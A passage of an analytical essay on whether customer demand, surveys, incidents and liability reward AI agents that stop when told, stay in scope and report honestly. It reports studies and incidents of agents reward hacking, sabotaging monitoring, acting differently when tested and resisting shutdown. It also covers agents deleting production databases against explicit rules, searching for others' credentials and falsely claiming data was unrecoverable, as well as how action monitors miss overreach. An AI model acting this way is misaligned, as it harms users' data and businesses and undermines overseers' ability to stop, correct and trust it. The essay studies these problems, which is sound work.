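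Whether this happens depends on how developers fix these failures. In an appendix on commercial incentives, Greenblatt sketches four ways AI companies might respond to them in the area they care about most, using AI to do AI research.

| What the company does | What follows for work that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Gathers good data and grades for research tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Little improvement, except in safety research that resembles ordinary AI engineering |
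| Concentrates on easily measured targets and trains agents to excel at them | No help |
| Develops methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can largely verify | Help with some safety research, but far too little to justify leaving such work to AI |
| Relies on general methods that carry good behaviour over from one kind of task to others | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless the AI is scheming against its developers, in which case it helps very little |

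Any of these could produce an agent that sells. The first two are probably the simplest, since they only require more of what developers already do, but they leave the hidden failures largely unchanged. The reply depends on developers taking the fourth route. Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives will not solve the problem but "might help a bunch", and he wants outsiders to press companies to shift some effort from raw capability to reducing sloppiness.

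He also mentions a fix that could backfire. Developers may respond to customers' irritation by training agents on real jobs, with rewards that depend on how those jobs turn out. That would correct much of the laziness, but it could also teach agents to care about whether anyone discovers a shortcut over weeks or months instead of minutes.

In the most direct experiment so far, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model knowledge of ways to cheat and then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, 2025). The model learned to cheat, and it also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research (Rogero, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, 2026). The researchers then applied a standard repair, training the model on human ratings of its answers. The misbehaviour disappeared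 from casual conversation but persisted in more complex tasks, so a customer who tried the model out by chatting with it would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers got better results from a different repair, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that when it cheated it was not learning to disobey. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why this works, and that later research found that common repairs, including this one, can leave bad behaviour that reappears when something in the situation triggers it. Penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning notes is riskier, because it can lead the model to keep cheating and stop writing about it. This is a milder form of what Carlsmith predicts about lies.

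So some repairs spread further than others, and the commercial argument depends on which kind customers are paying for. To find out, a developer could train an agent against a list of failures that customers complain about and hold back a second list that it never penalised. It would then plant faults of both kinds in realistic jobs, including some where the agent had strong reason to think nobody would check, and count how many the agent reported. If the repair generalises, both kinds of failure should decline together, and should continue to do so when more capable models face harder work.

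Suppose that before the repair an agent hides 20 faults in every 1,000 jobs, and the customer would eventually find ten of them. After the repair it hides nine, of which the customer would find one. The customer sees a 90% improvement, but the total number of hidden faults has fallen by only 55%. Customers will never complain about the other eight remaining faults, because they won't find them.

The agent must also behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and this is becoming harder to establish. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of test sessions that the model's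 awareness of being tested had affected a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company published almost nothing about the direction or size of this effect. Without that information, a good score could mean either that the repair worked everywhere or that the model recognised the test.

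## The case that customers reward autonomy instead

Customers might value deference little even if they could see everything an agent did. A retailer buys a migration agent so that its staff can do something else, and whenever the agent stops to ask a question, somebody has to come back and answer it. On this third view, developers compete to remove pauses because the agent that needs the least attention sells best. People who hold this view think that, for most of the time an agent is working, customers lose more when it stops than when it carries on, which is the opposite of what the commercial case assumed.

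### The person as the slowest part

The essayist Gwern made an early version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a reply to people who hoped to make AI safe by restricting it to advice. Such an AI would work like Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Gwern expected these systems to lose out to agents, partly because people are slow and partly because a system that can act can also learn faster.

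The point about slowness rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. When one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a migration takes ten hours, nine of work by the agent and one of waiting for a manager's approvals. Removing the approvals would save 10% of the time. If a new model does the agent's work ten times as fast, the job takes 1.9 hours. The approvals still take an hour, so removing them would save more than half the time.

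Gwern also argues that a human check can become worse than no check. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007 the programs were so strong that players increasingly won because their human opponent made a mistake, sometimes a slip of the mouse.

Gwern concludes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". Regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow their adoption, but Gwern expects the pressure to persist.

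### How people supervise agents

Usage data support part of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the researchers could follow whole sessions. In agents that other businesses had built on Anthropic's models, they could see only single actions, such as running one command. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking most of the classifications by hand.

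At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from the user's message until the agent stops.)

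Anthropic suggests that people stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but the averages do not show that the same people do both. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Their turns might last about twice as long when nobody has to approve anything, and if so, they interrupt no more often per hour than beginners.

Many interruptions have little to do with misbehaviour. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

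*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from Stanford, covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to public logging. These users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work in a further 45.7%, but they also handed over more of the work over time. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while *SWE-chat* found that agents rarely asked. About 69% of the *SWE-chat* data came from Claude Code, so a difference between products probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

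According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of its plans. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers and inserted one clearly dangerous command into each tester's stream of requests. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval. Even so, the result suggests that many of these pauses added little safety.

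In the off-switch example from the first section, deleting the records at once was worth 2 on average and asking a well-informed manager was worth 8. If the manager approves every good deletion but catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 30, or about 2.8. The benefit of asking over deleting at once falls from 6 to about 0.8, without accounting for the manager's time.

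### Selling time away from the keyboard

Developers have responded by removing pauses for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that with frequent approvals "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but at first let large organisations choose whether to turn it on.

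OpenAI built a similar reviewer for Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the reviewer cut stops for human approval by a factor of roughly 200. In their illustration, an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would previously have needed a person's approval. The reviewer approves 713 of these and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer alternative to four of the refused actions, and the other three go to a person.

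Consumer products have moved the same way. When OpenAI launched its web-browsing agent Operator in 2025, Futurism complained that Operator's requests for confirmation threw "a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for you. OpenAI's newer personal agents, called Dots, keep working after the user has left and can browse, send email and make purchases without waiting for instructions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI extended Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month in December.

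But Dots still pause in some situations. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a launch demonstration in which a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, suggests two meals, and waits for approval before ordering. Users can add rules that require approval or block an action, and only the user can change a password. Business customers get more control. OpenAI left Dots switched off by default for large organisations, and customers of Presence, its agent for jobs such as handling billing problems, decide when the agent must ask. So developers are removing pauses mostly where a mistake would do little harm, which is roughly consistent with the retailer's break-even rate for needless pauses.

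### Fewer questions, same stop

Gwern writes that people want to reach their destination without driving. A passenger who doesn't want to drive still wants the car to stop when she says so. The essay is about who chooses and carries out the actions, and gives no reason to expect customers to want an agent that ignores them. Developers even advertise that users can stop their agents. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that users could "stop tasks at any point".

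A customer who leaves an agent alone for hours may therefore care more about a reliable stop, since the agent can do more damage before anyone intervenes. But she also has fewer chances to use it. Suppose that under close supervision, the retailer's manager notices half of the ten bad runs a month in time, and each stop saves $49,000. An agent that stops in 99% of bad runs when told to is then worth 10 × 0.5 × 0.09 × $49,000 = $22,050 a month more than one that stops in 90%.

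Now the retailer gives its agent longer jobs, and each stop saves twice as much. The better agent is worth $44,100 if the manager still notices half of the bad runs, but only $8,820 if she notices one in ten. Longer unattended jobs make a reliable stop more valuable only if she still notices at least a quarter of the bad runs in time, which probably requires good alarms. Programmers may catch enough bad runs because they can test code easily, but Anthropic warns that oversight may develop differently where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

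Customers may also be able to stop an agent reliably without a deferential model. In a programming tool, the stop key usually halts the software that runs the model, so the model's tendencies hardly matter. They matter more when "stop" arrives as a message that the model must read and obey, as it did when Summer Yue tried to halt OpenClaw from her phone. People can also send instructions to a Dot by message, through Slack or Microsoft Teams. As agents work more in the background, more stop requests may arrive this way, which would give customers more reason to care how models respond.

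### Whether long jobs teach agents to keep going

Supporters of the third view can reply that customers may want agents that stop reliably and still get agents that stop less reliably. To sell agents that finish long jobs unattended, developers train them on long jobs and reward them for finishing. An agent trained that way might learn to treat any interruption as something to overcome. Trębacz and colleagues describe a similar effect for approvals, writing that optimising an agent to complete tasks "creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle". That is one reason they gave the decision to a separate reviewer.

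The shutdown trials by Biyani and colleagues offer some support. In sessions taken from real programmers' work, 25.8% of failures to stop came with an explanation that put the task first, and another 8% with a claim that the work was nearly finished. Kimi K3, one of the models, was told to stop because it had used 95% of its budget, and took this as a reason to hurry, citing a need "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On one coding benchmark, the failure rate rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end. On the other benchmark it peaked mid-session, and in the real sessions it showed no clear trend, so the trials show no general pattern of agents becoming harder to stop as they approach the finish.

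Comparing the models also gives the reply little support. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, which had the best records in the main trials, both come from developers that sell agents for long unattended work. Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 runs an agent that carries out tasks across applications and files. Anthropic tested Fable 5 in auto mode. If selling autonomy reliably made models harder to interrupt, these two should have done badly.

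However, Fable 5's record depended partly on being able to verify the request. Without a signature check, it often kept working on one coding benchmark, whereas GPT-5.6-Sol failed to stop in at most 3.7% of trials on either benchmark. Across all seven models, in 77% of the failures in these unsigned trials, the agent carried on without refusing or asking for more time. Some of these failures may have reflected reasonable doubt about who was asking, but a customer watching from a distance would see only an agent that had ignored her.

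Older findings suggest that resistance to shutdown is a side effect of training, but they don't show that training on long tasks causes it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Those models were answering questionnaires, however, and training on human feedback differs from rewarding finished tasks. Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Biyani and colleagues discuss, found that some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. An unfinished task can evidently be enough to provoke resistance, but their result doesn't show whether training on longer tasks makes resistance more likely.

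A direct test would train one copy of a model on short jobs and another on long unattended jobs, then send both the same stop requests. None of these studies did that. Comparing finished products can't replace this test, because a developer that trains a model to persist may also train it to stop.

There is some evidence that developers can do both. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents in a simple game where pressing a button delayed shutdown. Their reward discourages an agent from favouring longer games over shorter ones, while still encouraging it to do well within whatever length it gets. They measure the result with a neutrality score,

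−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the agent's behaviour leads to a game of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that always plays the longer game scores 0, and one that plays each half the time scores 1. An agent with no preference about length has no reason to resist shutdown for the sake of future gains. Whether this carries over from a simple game to an agent that runs a retailer's database is another matter.

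### Which behaviours are at risk

The clearest effect of customers' demand for autonomy is that agents ask less, but some kinds of question are affected more than others. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped of its own accord, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops), and only 11% of the time to get approval before acting. Customers rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they engage with choices, and Anthropic says that it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. Agents will probably keep asking what customers want long after they stop asking for permission to run commands.

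Staying in scope is more at risk, because permission requests also kept the agent within its limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" also tried to delete the shared copies of the code. Another hit a login error and searched for credentials belonging to other people or tasks. Auto mode's checker missed 17% of 52 real attempts to overstep, mostly because it treated a related instruction as permission. When the checker blocks an action, the agent normally tries another approach, and a person hears about it only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic designed it this way to avoid "bringing back interruptions".

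Customers may still be safer in auto mode than with manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the two groups of users may differ, but the lower rate in auto mode is consistent with the experiment with the testers. However, the protection comes from an external control, and a good control reduces demand for a better-behaved model. If the checker quietly stops an agent from using the wrong password, the customer loses nothing and has little reason to pay for an agent that wouldn't have tried.

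Stopping on command is the behaviour this pressure is most likely to leave intact, because people interrupt agents every day for ordinary reasons and would notice if it stopped working. They also want agents to take correction well, which depends partly on ability. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks with changes to their instructions. When the change added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached the right result within 30 further actions about 55% of the time. Some of the failures were on tasks that were simply too hard for the model, and developers have a commercial reason to reduce all of these failures.

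Developers could still neglect stopping if their measures of progress leave it out. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real programming sessions, scores agents partly on how much correction a simulated user has to give, and stronger agents need less. That is a sensible measure of what customers want, but the simulated user can't interrupt an agent mid-turn, so an agent gets no credit for stopping well.

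## What business customers ask for and what they buy

In surveys during 2026, business customers said they were growing more cautious about agents, but they kept buying them. Most of the caution took the form of approvals, monitoring and permissions, which a company can add without changes to the model.

### Who approves changes to live systems

The technology news site VentureBeat regularly surveys companies about their agents, and asks whether they let agents change live systems without human review once automated tests have passed. The retailer, for example, might let an agent rewrite the checkout page and put it online by itself. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August, 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents either allowed some such changes or were building towards it within a year, down from 75%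 in July. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

Those are large changes for one month, and the sample was small. August's 140 respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and only about 118 of them worked at companies with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. July's respondents were a separate group with fewer final purchasing decision-makers, although the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. June's figure was 66% of 157 companies, according to nocode.tech, so July's may have been unusually high, though the June percentage may include companies without agents. This group of customers probably became warier over the summer, but by less than the headline suggests.

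The question is also narrower than whether customers want deference. A company that keeps human approval is asking for a pause, which counts against the view that customers pay only for autonomy. But the company's own procedure creates that pause. If the agent has no permission to publish the checkout page, it makes little difference whether it would have waited for approval.

VentureBeat also asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year. Human review came top with 30%, followed by monitoring of live systems (26%) and automated testing (21%). Only 11% chose safety and policy evaluation, which covers whether an agent refuses when it should, follows policy and avoids harmful output. Of the options, this was the closest to examining an agent's trained disposition. Another 11% expected no increase at all. Respondents could pick only one answer, so the other 89%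 may still spend something on safety evaluation.

Business customers' own tests are not very reliable. Among respondents whose companies test before deployment, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of the company's customers within the past year. Many of those failures were presumably ordinary bugs, but companies still often learn how an agent behaves only after buying it. They also increasingly test agents with software from a company that sells agents. The share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August.

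Bad experiences don't necessarily make customers more careful, either. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that in July, the companies that had suffered such a failure were the most likely to remove people from the process. This may be because heavy users of agents have more failures and also more to gain from automation. But the commercial argument depends on customers reacting to failures by demanding better agents, and these companies seem to have reacted partly by supervising agents less.

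### Overstepping agents and the means to stop them

Most large companies that use agents have seen one overstep. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a survey by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), in which 29% of respondents reported a measurable effect on their organisation and about 36% reported a near miss. The survey used a broad definition, quoted by TechInformed, that counted any agent acting outside its "intended scope or authorized access". This includes agents that used a permission nobody had meant to give them. Such cases must be common, because only 33% of respondents limited agents to the minimum access they needed, although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more than that.

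Other surveys give different rates for similar events. In Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), 49.8% of respondents confirmed or suspected that an agent had done something in the past year that their organisation "did not intend, expect, or explicitly authorize". That figure includes suspected incidents and may include harmless ones, but 41.9% of those respondents said the action had changed or deleted data. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that only 8% of organisations said their agents never exceeded their permissions.

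Most companies cannot stop an agent automatically. In Salt Security's survey, only 17.5% could do so when an agent behaved unexpectedly in a live system. Most could intervene only by hand or by taking the whole application down. EMA found that 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an agent's overstep within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. These figures describe companies' tools and don't measure whether agents would obey a request to stop. But they suggest that an agent trained to stop when asked could be useful, since a retailer could then halt a refund without taking its whole store offline.

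Customers want different amounts of autonomy for different tasks. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations let agents run by themselves on low-risk tasks but had people review riskier actions, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran agents fully autonomously. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (The Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that 77% require human approval, even though 90% plan to pursue autonomous IT. The 70% and 77% figures could both be true, because a company can let agents act alone on some jobs and require approval on others.

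*Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which the share of technology companies that barred AI from deciding autonomously in certain high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter. Every company in the survey was deploying agents. A company with one forbidden use counts towards the 67% even if its agents act freely in everything else.

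Managers also want quicker approvals. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). For the retailer, that would mean fewer needless pauses while keeping the useful ones. The survey is only partly about agents, though, because it covered everything from chatbots to process automation.

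The present caution may be temporary. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 61% of leaders expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. If they are right, demand for approvals will shrink, and companies will have to rely more on the agents themselves or on automatic barriers.

### What distrust costs developers

Customers' caution gives developers a commercial reason to act only if it reduces sales, and there is some evidence that it does. In the EMA survey, about 30% of agent pilots had been halted indefinitely or permanently, and security risk was a major factor in 48.5% of those cases. Security concerns therefore helped halt about one pilot in seven. But "security" includes leaks and outside attackers, so disobedient agents can account for only some of these cases.

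Companies that keep using agents after a pilot often give them routine work. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 companies by Infosys, an IT services company, and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents were doing simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The report concludes that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling". Fortune (2025) reported on a survey of 603 leaders in which 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks. The samples are too different to show a trend, but both surveys suggest that developers could sell much more if customers trusted their agents with important work.

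Many of these figures come from companies with something to sell.

| Survey | Who answered | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | 140 readers and panel members | VentureBeat, a news publisher |
| EMA | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Cequence Security, which sells agent controls |
| Salt Security | More than 380 technology and security professionals | Salt Security, which sells agent controls |
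| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | No sponsor named; Pogorelec quotes the head of Avanade, a consultancy |
| KPMG | Leaders in the technology sector | KPMG, which sells advice on AI |
| Infosys and HfS | 500 companies worldwide | Infosys, which sells IT services |

Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* presents the EMA results alongside a description of the company's products. Salt Security (2026) announced a product called Autonomous Defense two weeks after its survey appeared. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures on scope come from *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by Zenity, which also sells agent security. These commercial interests don't make the answers false. Salt's respondents also don't represent all organisations that use agents, as Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents,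 survey says* (2026) points out.

The sponsors' choice of questions may matter more than any exaggeration. A company that sells permission systems will pay to find out how many customers lack one. Nobody sells trained deference as a separate product, so nobody has the same reason to pay for a survey about it. The surveys therefore probably overstate how much demand is concentrated on external controls.

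### Two deleted databases

What customers do after an agent ignores them is better evidence than what they tell researchers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executives' records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent admitted breaking explicit instructions not to proceed without approval. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

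Lemkin publicly asked how anyone could use such an agent for real work "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to SFist (2025), offered a refund. Within days, Replit began automatically separating test databases from live ones. It also improved its system for restoring data and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan and chat but not change the code.

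All three are changes to the system around the model. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad as saying that separating the databases would prevent the problem "categorically", a promise that no amount of training could support. The planning mode would make the freeze a setting instead of a request that the agent could ignore. Such changes are probably the right first response, since a company can add a restriction over a weekend, while retraining a model takes much longer. They also mean that Replit could satisfy its customer without an agent that respects a freeze.

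Lemkin kept using Replit. SaaStr later said that he had built more than ten working applications in 125 days with agents like Replit's, and that people had used those applications over 750,000 times. But he told Fortune that when the agent said data was gone, he would now challenge it instead of believing it. The Stack called the affair mostly a social media storm and suggested that Lemkin should have checked the instructions. The false report did Replit very little harm, because the customer took on the job of checking.

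The second deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using an agent from the programming-tool company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that a credential did not match. It then found a password-like token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and used it to delete a storage volume that held both the live database and the recent backups. *Cursor AI Deletes PocketOS Production Database in 9 Seconds* adds that the agent later acknowledged breaking several explicit rules, including one against guessing.

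The deletion took nine seconds, so even an agent that always stopped when asked would not have helped. Crane needed an agent that kept to its task, or a token that could not delete a database. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that he blamed both the agent and Railway. He had not realised that the token gave so much access. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers. PocketOS eventually got the data back, and everyone there went back to coding with AI, according to *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, though they may have changed supplier.

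The deletions are not in doubt, but much of what either agent "confessed" deserves little weight, because a model asked why it did something will usually produce a plausible story. Two founders with large audiences are also a poor sample, since customers who quietly cancel a contract don't make the news. Both men recovered their data, and a company that had lost everything might have behaved differently. Still, these were about as bad as failures of deference get in ordinary business software, and neither founder gave up on agents.

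### Barriers and alarms

Businesses can now buy tools for stopping an agent from companies that didn't help build it. SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* (2026) describes a product that learns how an agent normally behaves and halts it mid-task if it acts differently. Such a product could replace demand for a deferential model or increase it, depending on what the product does.

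In the retailer's sum, the 99% agent left 0.1 unstopped runs a month and the 90% agent left one, a difference worth $44,100. Suppose the retailer now buys a barrier that halts 80% of the runs its agent fails to stop, so that each of those costs only $1,000. The better agent now prevents 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 expensive failures a month, which is worth

0.18 × $49,000 = $8,820.

The barrier makes a better-trained agent worth four fifths less to the retailer. If the barrier caught only 30%, the better agent would still be worth $30,870.

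An alarm, by contrast, makes obedience worth more, because someone then knows to type "stop". If an alarm raised the share of bad runs noticed in time from 5% to 50%, the more obedient agent would save the retailer ten times as much as it would without the alarm.

Companies currently seem to have more alarms and approval steps than barriers that block an action automatically. When the Cloud Security Alliance asked what happens if an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents said a human must approve the action, 24% said it is logged, and only 11% said it is blocked automatically. Customers therefore still have reasons to care how the agent responds. However, new products such as Sweet Security's are barriers, and so is the second model that checks actions in Anthropic's auto mode. If companies come to rely on barriers, a trained disposition to stop will probably lose commercial value.

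Barriers could also make a better-behaved agent more valuable, because a customer that trusts its barrier may hand over more dangerous work. If the retailer, trusting its barrier, gave the agent jobs in which an unstopped failure costs $250,000, the better agent would be worth 0.18 × $249,000 = $44,820 a month, slightly more than before the retailer bought the barrier. A barrier also records each attempt it blocks. Over a year, the 90% agent would make about 12 attempts that needed blocking and the 99% agent about one, so a retailer that tried both could see which behaved better.

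Customers need good records to make that comparison, and most don't have them. Only 12.5% of Salt Security's respondents could consistently trace everything their agents did, from the instruction to the result. Nearly two thirds would need hours or days to reconstruct what one agent did the day before. In the EMA survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what one agent had done in the past 30 days.

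The retailer cannot buy honest progress reports from an outside supplier, because honest reporting depends on the model. Separating Replit's databases would have saved Lemkin's data, but it would not have stopped the agent from telling him that the data was beyond recovery. A product that flags unusual behaviour would have particular trouble with an agent that always leaves faults out of its reports, because leaving them out is normal for that agent. External controls therefore compete with training mainly as ways to stop an agent and keep it within scope.

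### Whether the demand reaches training

Claw Times, summarising several waves of VentureBeat's research, reports that between 68% and 72% of respondents in every wave ranked preventing unauthorised actions as their top priority. But they want permissions in the surrounding software to prevent those actions. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, similarly found that companies were uncertain about vendors' security and permission systems and wanted to impose their own. If customers want an outcome and don't mind how they get it, they will usually buy the cheapest method, and a permission system is often cheaper than a better model.

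Advisers encourage this. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations for a report that Markovic (2026) describes in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. The report recommends setting security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". This is good security practice, and PocketOS would have been better off following it. But AWS has a commercial interest in the advice, because it sells the infrastructure in which customers set such limits.

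One executive in the Business Standard article, Arun Ramchandran, traces the problem to training. He runs QBurst, a software company that supplies businesses, and sees a conflict between alignment and capability that comes from "rewards and reinforcement learning". This resembles the worry about outcome-based training. However, he advises most companies to use cheaper and less capable models for now. If many customers did so, the makers of the most capable models would lose sales and have a reason to find out why, but they might equally conclude that they should cut their prices.

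Complaints also have to pass through an intermediary. Crane dealt with Cursor, but only Anthropic could retrain the model. An intermediary like Cursor may help, because it can see far more sessions than any one customer and has the expertise to compare models. If its users kept leaving because one model ignored their rules, it could steer them towards another, and the first model's developer would notice that loss of business sooner than the loss of PocketOS. But Cursor could also do what Replit did and add its own restrictions.

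Replit's announcements don't prove that the deletion had no effect on anyone's training. Developers release new models every few months and rarely say which complaint led to which improvement. Biyani and colleagues found that recent models stop reliably when they can verify the request. Customers' complaints may be part of the reason, as may the developers' own use of agents or their safety research. A clear example of demand influencing training would be a developer that changed its training because it was losing contracts over disobedience, then won the contracts back.

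Purchase contracts could connect customer demand more directly to training models to stop when asked. Okta, which sells identity controls, found in its *Survey* (2026) that security was a priority for businesses buying agents, but a seller can meet a security requirement entirely with software around the model. To reward trained deference, a contract would have to specify how the model itself behaves. For example, it could require that the agent ignore no more than 1% of verified stop requests in an agreed test, with the customer's permission system switched off. Based on their results in Biyani and colleagues' trials, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 would meet this requirement, but Qwen 3.8 27B would not. A developer whose model exceeded the limit would lose the sale unless it improved the model's training.

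AWS's advice creates a weaker version of the same incentive without a contract. It tells companies to treat a new agent like an employee on probation, approving its actions at first and giving it more autonomy once it has proved reliable. An agent that behaves well under supervision gets more work and earns its developer more money, so developers have a reason to train for good behaviour during probation. It is harder for customers to judge whether that behaviour lasts once supervision ends, and checks have already proved inadequate at the 61% of companies whose tested agents or features later failed in front of customers.

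## Whether liability and insurance make deferential agents cheaper

A developer can also have to pay damages to people who never bought its agent. In the retailer example, the more deferential agent lost most of its advantage when $40,000 of each $50,000 loss fell on shoppers who never sued. If the shoppers could sue and win, one of the companies involved would have to pay that $40,000, and an agent that prevented the loss would again be worth buying. How much liability increases demand for deferential agents depends on what an injured person has to prove and whether the losing side can pay.

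### Suing over an ignored "stop"

Suppose the retailer also has an agent run the conveyor belts in its warehouse. A visiting delivery driver catches his sleeve in a belt. The supervisor messages the agent to stop, but it runs the belt for another 20 seconds to finish an order, and the driver's arm breaks.

The driver first has to decide whom to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility can fall on the model's developer, a cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. The driver would probably sue several of them, starting with the retailer. The developer has a direct reason to change how it trains the model only if a claim reaches it.

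One route is a negligence claim. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that developers, like everyone else, owe reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. This duty arises under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, and doesn't require a contract, so the driver can rely on it even though he has never dealt with the developer. He has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused his injury.

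In practice, he needs to name a precaution that the developer could have taken. American judges sometimes use a rule of thumb called the Hand formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

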